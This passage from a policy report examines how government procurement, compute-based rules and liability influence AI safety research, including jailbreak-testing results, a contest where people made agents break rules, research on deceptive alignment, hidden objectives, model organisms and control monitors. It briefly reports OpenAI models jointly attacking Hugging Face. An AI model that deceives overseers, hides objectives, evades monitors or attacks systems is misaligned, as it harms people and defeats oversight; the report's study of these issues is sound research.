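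For a while, civilian agencies seemed likely to make the same demand. *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to GSA's March draft, which would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for the length of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the licence as covering "any lawful Government purpose" and reports that GSA retreated from it in June. The final clause still overrides a supplier's terms where they conflict.

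### Public money for testing and research

Governments have been less confrontational when they test models or pay for research. The UK AI Security Institute does much of its testing itself. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, and neither side normally pays the other, so the institute isn't a customer in the usual sense. Its findings can still embarrass a developer or help it fix a weakness.

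In late 2025 the institute reported how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. For questions about biological weapons, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The second model's developer had built better safeguards, but the comparison does not show whether government testing was the reason.

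The institute also supports testing by outsiders. In 2025 it helped sponsor a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The contest produced a large public record of how agents fail. Prize money helped pay for this new knowledge, which came from people attacking the models rather than from the developers.

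The EU AI Office's tender is a more ordinary purchase, divided into six contracts. Five concern particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The contractors are to help the office model these risks and build tests for them. Some of this work will be research, because good tests for loss of control don't yet exist. The office will use the results to enforce the AI Act. No major results appear to be public. The money goes to specialist testers, so it affects developers only if the new tests make their legal duties harder to meet.

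Safeguarded AI comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research. It is an attempt at safety by design, and its intended product would work in four steps:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of the system that the AI will help to run, such as an electricity grid.
2. They state in the same mathematical language what must not happen, such as a blackout.
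3. An AI system proposes how to run the grid and supplies a proof that the probability of a blackout stays below a chosen limit.
4. A simpler program checks the proof and blocks the proposal if the proof fails.

A person would not have to trust the AI or understand how it reached its proposal. The weak point is the first step, modelling the grid, because a valid proof about an inaccurate model guarantees little about the real grid. ARIA planned to give up to £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning part, but later dropped that plan and put more effort into the mathematical tools. The programme has supported theory and software, but does not appear to have produced a system that an electricity company could buy. ARIA specifies a goal as a customer would, but its funding is closer to a grant than a purchase because it doesn't run an electricity grid and won't use the product.

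DARPA has paid for research on reliable AI for longer, mostly under contract. In its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, teams built systems that could explain their own decisions and tested the explanations on users. The programme's leaders concluded that different users need different explanations, and that an explanation helps most when the task is hard enough for the user to need it. A later programme, GARD, dealt with attacks that deceive AI systems and produced free software for testing defences. DARPA passed the software to the Pentagon's AI office. The contractors included universities, IBM and Google researchers.

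In its more recent AI Quantified programme, DARPA is looking for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. Nobody can yet supply such a guarantee, and the programme doesn't seem to include a promise that the armed forces will buy only systems that have one. Without that promise, a university team can still accept the contract, but a large developer has little reason to add its own money.

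### Paying more for safer systems

One of Arbel's proposals for supplying the missing commercial reward is a tax credit for buyers of AI services that have passed a safety certification. A business might get back 10% of what it paid a certified supplier. Foreign developers would also have to meet the American criteria for their customers to get the credit. Arbel compares this with tax advantages for energy-efficient products, which he says led manufacturers in Korea, Japan and China to redesign their goods.

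Arbel's second proposal is an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that lead in safety. They would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory procedures and access to government data for safety research. Arbel calls this a market guarantee, but a company could spend heavily on safety, join the charter and still lose every contract to a more capable product. An advance market commitment, like the one for pneumococcal vaccines, would be a firmer promise.

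He also suggests that companies should be able to patent safety methods but be required to license them to everyone at modest royalties. Rivals could then adopt a method quickly while its inventor still earned something from it, which would address the appropriability problem. The scheme would suit a new piece of software better than a general finding about how models reason, because American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas.

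The tax credit and the charter both depend on someone being able to tell which systems are safe. Arbel proposes certifying systems for, among other things, resistance to hostile inputs and to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. No accepted test for deceptive alignment exists, because a model that pretended well would pass.

Certification can fail even when a property is easy to measure. In 2010 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office applied for the government's Energy Star efficiency label for 20 invented products and got it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began to require tests by independent laboratories. This worked for appliances because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but neither an independent laboratory nor the developer could measure deceptive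 alignment.

Arbel accepts that complete criteria may not exist yet, but argues that the government could start with "common sense certification requirements" and update them once or twice a year as researchers learn more. He adds that the incentives these requirements create could produce the knowledge needed for better standards, so waiting for perfect criteria would delay research that might supply them.

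This is a good answer to the claim that certification must wait, but a simple criterion may not lead to any research. Suppose two developers each sell $1 billion of AI services a year to American businesses, and both already do everything the first certificate requires. A 10% credit would cost the government $200 million a year and make AI cheaper, but it would give neither developer a reason to learn anything new. Only a later criterion that existing methods cannot meet would reward research.

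The timing of updates to the certification criteria affects whether developers find it worthwhile to do the research needed to meet them. Suppose being the only certified supplier would add $60 million a year to a developer's profit, and the research costs $50 million and has a 50% chance of success. If rivals catch up after one year, the research brings in $30 million on average, which is less than it costs. If they take two years, it brings in $60 million on average, which makes it worth doing. The government could help by announcing difficult criteria several years ahead and leaving them in place long enough for the first company to profit. Updating them every six months would keep the certificate current but could leave that company too little time to profit.

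A government could also pay for a narrower result that it can check, rather than certify safety as a whole, such as a method that warns officials which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model handles 10,000 applications for benefits and makes 500 mistakes. If the method flags 1,000 applications that include 450 of the mistakes, staff can correct those, leaving 50 mistakes among the other 9,000. The error rate in the unchecked applications falls from 5% to about 0.6%. The agency can verify this by having staff review a random sample, without knowing how the method works.

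A government could promise a large order to the first supplier whose system reached a stated error rate, set lower than current methods achieve. If the order were large enough, this would meet the main conditions under which government purchasing has led companies to do research. The approach would work for common mistakes, which show up in a sample of reasonable size. But testing a sample would reveal almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten million uses, or about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

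## Which kinds of safety work respond

Government purchasing is likely to encourage research on common mistakes more than research on hidden dangers, because buyers can check for common mistakes more easily. Compute-based rules and liability probably also encourage some kinds of safety research more than others. No study appears to have measured these differences directly. The closest evidence is what AI companies have chosen to study and what they stood to gain from it.

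### A prediction from 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 categories, placing each paper in the category that fits it best. To find the papers, Delaney, Guest and Williams read the posts on the companies' websites and searched an online archive for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept only research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, which excluded, for example, work on deleting one person's data from a model.

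Companies also do research that they never publish, so Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would benefit a company by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation or making its products more useful. The last two columns of the table summarise their judgments.

| Kind of research | Papers | Reasons for a company to do it | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|---|
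| Training models with human feedback | 31 (39%) | Chatbots become more helpful and less offensive | Some methods need years of work |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | It attracts skilled staff and could lead to better models | Customers rarely notice, and it could hasten costly rules |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Companies can sell models for riskier uses | A more cautious model may perform less well |
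| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Regulators want them, and the company can shape the tests | A failed test looks bad |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 (4%) | It could prevent accidents that lead to lawsuits | It may make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Reliable answers are worth more | Some of the work is still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Few | It would not improve current products |
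| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | It helps with privacy law and prevents embarrassing leaks | It adds little to a product's usefulness |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Few | Findings could alarm people, prompt new rules or become evidence in court |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | AI agents will need to work together | Nobody knows whom to blame for an accident |
| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model can do) | 0 | A company could use a model it does not fully trust | It suggests that the company's models have bad intentions |

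A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can test whether safety methods correct the behavior. The name comes from biology, where scientists study mice because experiments on people would be too dangerous.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and no large decline in the four largest categories.

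### How the prediction turned out

The series covering ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also sorts safety papers by kind. Its totals start in 2019, but 91% of the papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals mostly reflect work published after the company research that Delaney and colleagues studied.

| Kind of research | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
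| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot fully check) | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
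| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| All others | 39 | 1.7% |

The prediction about multi-agent safety has held up fairly well. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their count of zero was too low because their search missed some work at Google DeepMind, including a set of scenarios for testing whether AI systems cooperate. Still, the subject makes up less than 2% of the conference papers. OpenAI's models worked together when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which gives companies a new reason to study multi-agent safety. Few papers prompted by the attack could have appeared yet.

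Safety by design also remains rare. The nearest conference category is agent foundations, where researchers try to define ideas such as "goal" and "agent" mathematically. The series has no separate category for systems with proofs of safety, so it may include some of that work under other categories.

The prediction about model organisms seems to hold for conference papers but not for work at companies. Only five conference papers were classified as model organisms research, though a language model assigned each paper to a single category and may have put similar work under scheming and deception. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists model organisms among the subjects of Anthropic's research fellowship. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI also supervise work on them at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In 2025 Anthropic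 researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. Their analysis deliberately left out the beliefs of a company's staff and leaders. If staff think a subject matters, a company may study it even when its commercial incentives would discourage the research, and an evaluator could wrongly credit a new law for that work.

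Control also appears in only nine conference papers, but companies have begun to use it. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI has a model that reads the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents and alerts staff when an agent seems to be breaking the rules. A count of conference papers might miss both any research that went into building such a system and the daily work of running it, which is safety practice.

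From January 2023 to May 2026, the institute counted 46 research papers relevant to extreme risks from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Together, the three companies published 22 in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. The count does not separate the kinds of research, so it cannot be used to test the prediction. It also excludes model cards, another name for system cards.

### Interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities

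Legal duties do not seem to determine which safety research people do. Compute-based rules call directly for tests of dangerous capabilities, whereas few laws require anyone to understand a model's internal workings. Yet conferences have accepted about 12 interpretability papers for every paper on dangerous-capability tests.

Academic fashion may explain part of this. Robustness was the largest safety subject at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023, when no major law rewarded the change. Interpretability also suits universities, because a student can publish a new finding about a small model. But fashion can explain almost any pattern after the fact, so it deserves little weight.

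Access is a more concrete explanation. A test for dangerous capabilities is most useful on the best models, preferably before release and with their safeguards switched off. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gives this access to only a very limited number of testing partners. It also gives outside safety researchers free use of its ordinary models, usually up to $1,000 worth. If each attempt at a difficult task cost $20, that would pay for 50 attempts.

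The UK AI Security Institute has early access to companies' models and publishes at conferences. Its *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at that conference, on subjects from safeguards against misuse to the risk of losing control of a model. If access were wider, other researchers might also publish more tests.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation. A company has good reason not to publish test questions about making a biological weapon, and later models might learn the answers from a published test. But publishing ways to defeat a model's safeguards is also risky, and the conferences have still accepted 286 papers on red-teaming. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by AI scientists from several countries, lists risk evaluations among the areas where developers could benefit from sharing what they know.

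The main reason is probably that people publish these tests elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of papers and blog posts, lists 53 items on such tests, almost as many as the three conferences accepted in eight years. Of these, 34 cover testing capabilities, 13 cover testing whether AI can act independently and 6 cover weapons of mass destruction. The catalogue uses broader categories, and some of its items may be conference papers, but the difference is large. It also omits some tests that companies describe only in model cards.

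Companies had started on these tests before the compute-based rules took effect, as they had with safety frameworks. Delaney and colleagues studied company papers from before August 2024, and 11% of them were on safety evaluations.

The shortage of conference papers is therefore weak evidence about whether the rules have produced research. A better approach would be to compare the model cards companies published before and after August 2025, counting new test methods separately from repeated ones. The rules have not yet led to much published research at companies that did little before. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits xAI with no papers on extreme risks up to May 2026, although the company might have devised new tests and described them only in a model card.

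Regulation also gives companies a reason to control how tests develop. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company may prefer to write its own tests, both to suit its way of working and to make them easy for its models to pass. A developer might respond to the rules with real research on testing and still leave regulators with an inadequate test. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and charities fund test design even if companies already do plenty of it.

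### Harms in products already on sale

Delaney and colleagues concentrated on making models safe before release. Strauss and colleagues, who compared companies and universities, also looked for research on what happens after people start using the models. They searched all the generative AI papers in their comparison for words connected with eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' mentioned any of them.

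Companies published 24 papers on accuracy but only 8 on misinformation, while universities published 28 on accuracy and 53 on misinformation. Across all generative AI research, universities published 2.3 times as many papers as companies. Accuracy covered false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people.

These figures depend heavily on the search terms. The medical search used "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research, and others may have just described new products. The amount of research on harm in these areas could therefore be larger or smaller than the totals suggest.

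Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their studies of emotional dependence on ChatGPT in March 2025, the last month of the sample, so the search may have missed them. *Brainrot* (2026) also argues that researchers overlook addiction, along with the loss of skills that people hand over to AI. Other gaps may have narrowed, since Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on filtering and moderation, while the conference series has 199 on safeguards.

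They argue that lawsuits over harm from AI are "a useful guide to what AI safety research to prioritize". The chatbot cases give this some support. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Referring users to a crisis line would not solve that problem, so the case drew attention to a research question.

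But the number of lawsuits also depends on who can sue. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, developers faced nearly 30 suits over copyright and only a few over self-harm. They found just five papers on copyright, so a funder who set priorities by the number of lawsuits would have put copyright research first. Publishers can easily recognise their own work and can afford lawyers, unlike many other people harmed by AI, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened.

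The number of lawsuits also changes only after people have been hurt. A lawsuit is good evidence that someone needed better protection, but the company may already know how to provide it. Before paying for research, a funder would have to check whether an existing method could have prevented the harm.

Even then, outside researchers often lack data on how people use AI models, because companies keep those records to themselves. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics samples of the records with private details protected, and giving accredited auditors more access. Companies that share data would need some legal protection. This would be a supply-side measure, since it would make the research cheaper.

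### The levers compared

The table combines this evidence with what is known about the three levers. "Observed" means the research, or demand for it, has appeared in AI alongside the lever, though the lever may not have caused it. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from another industry, and "predicted" means it comes only from theory.

| Kind of work | Compute-based rules | Liability | Procurement |
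|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Predicted: weak, as no rule sets a required level | Predicted: moderate, for answers that injure users | Observed: the Department of War wanted fewer restrictions |
| Interpretability | Predicted: weak, as few duties require it | Predicted: mixed, as findings can fix flaws or become evidence | Observed: DARPA paid for systems that explain their decisions |
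| Robustness and red-teaming | Predicted: moderate, as EU rules require attacks on models | Inferred from medical devices: a small shift towards safety | Observed: DARPA paid for free testing software |
| Safeguards against misuse | Predicted: moderate, as EU rules require developers to reduce serious risks | Inferred from implants: developers may drop risky customers instead | Predicted: weak, as known methods satisfy current contracts |
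| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Observed: developers run them, but most started before the rules | Predicted: mixed, as insurers may want results that could become evidence | Observed: the EU is paying specialists to build them |
| Multi-agent safety | Predicted: weak, as duties mostly concern one developer's model | Predicted: weak, as blame is unclear | Inferred from lasers: possible if an agency buys groups of agents and can test them |
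| Safety by design | Inferred from nuclear reactors: rules may favour existing designs | Predicted: weak, as benefits are distant | Observed: DARPA pays for research without an apparent promise to buy |
| Model organisms | Predicted: weak, as findings could lead to stricter rules | Predicted: negative, as findings show what a company knew | Predicted: weak, as the agency gets no product |
| Harms to users of chatbots | Predicted: weak, as American rules cover only catastrophes | Observed: OpenAI measured emotional reliance while families were suing it | Predicted: weak, as officials are not the users most at risk |

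Sixteen of the 27 entries rest on theory alone. Five of the seven observations concern procurement, which may make procurement look more powerful than it is. A research contract specifies the work it funds, so anyone can see the connection, but outsiders may never learn that a rule or lawsuit led a company to start a project.

The entries for liability could change if governments made insurance compulsory. Trout expects insurers to enforce minimum protections against catastrophes, which would probably force careless companies to improve. But if companies could provide those protections with existing methods, the most careful ones would have no new reason to do research.

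### What makes a kind of work responsive

A measurable result helps most with rules and purchasing, because an official can check whether the company has succeeded. One example is unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The GDPR gives people a right to have an organisation erase their data. A developer could remove someone's data from a model by retraining it from scratch, but that would be extremely expensive. Delaney and colleagues report that unlearning research first attracted interest because of privacy issues such as this right. More than 1,000 teams later entered a Google DeepMind competition to find better methods.

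Researchers have since used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks fell almost to random guessing, with little loss of ability elsewhere. Unlearning may be the clearest case in AI of a legal duty encouraging useful safety research. However, the GDPR is not a compute-based rule, and nobody has compared the growth of unlearning research with what would have happened without the GDPR.

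A measurable duty may fail if nobody can meet it. China's draft rules of 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the government removed this requirement from the final version. Delaney and colleagues think lawmakers probably realised it was impossible to meet. American purchasing officials similarly settled for reasonable efforts to make models accurate. Governments may therefore drop the demands that would have required research. The GDPR avoided this problem because developers could comply by expensive means while researchers looked for cheaper ones.

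Companies have more reason to fund safety research that prevents harm soon, because they value money now more than money later. Suppose a project would prevent $100 million in damages, and the company expects a return of 15% a year on its investments. Preventing the damages next year is worth about $87 million today, while preventing them 15 years from now is worth about $12 million, even if the company is certain the project will work. This favors research on today's chatbots over research on the dangers of much more capable systems.

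An identifiable victim matters mainly for liability, which also requires the victim to know which company was responsible. If several companies' trading agents together crash a market, investors may know how much they lost but not which company to sue. A rule or contract can avoid this problem by requiring companies to test their agents together before anyone is hurt.

Companies do more research on a safety technique when it has commercial uses, which gives governments less reason to encourage that research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, and it then became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A government that judged a policy by the growth of such research could easily credit the policy with growth that came from commercial demand.
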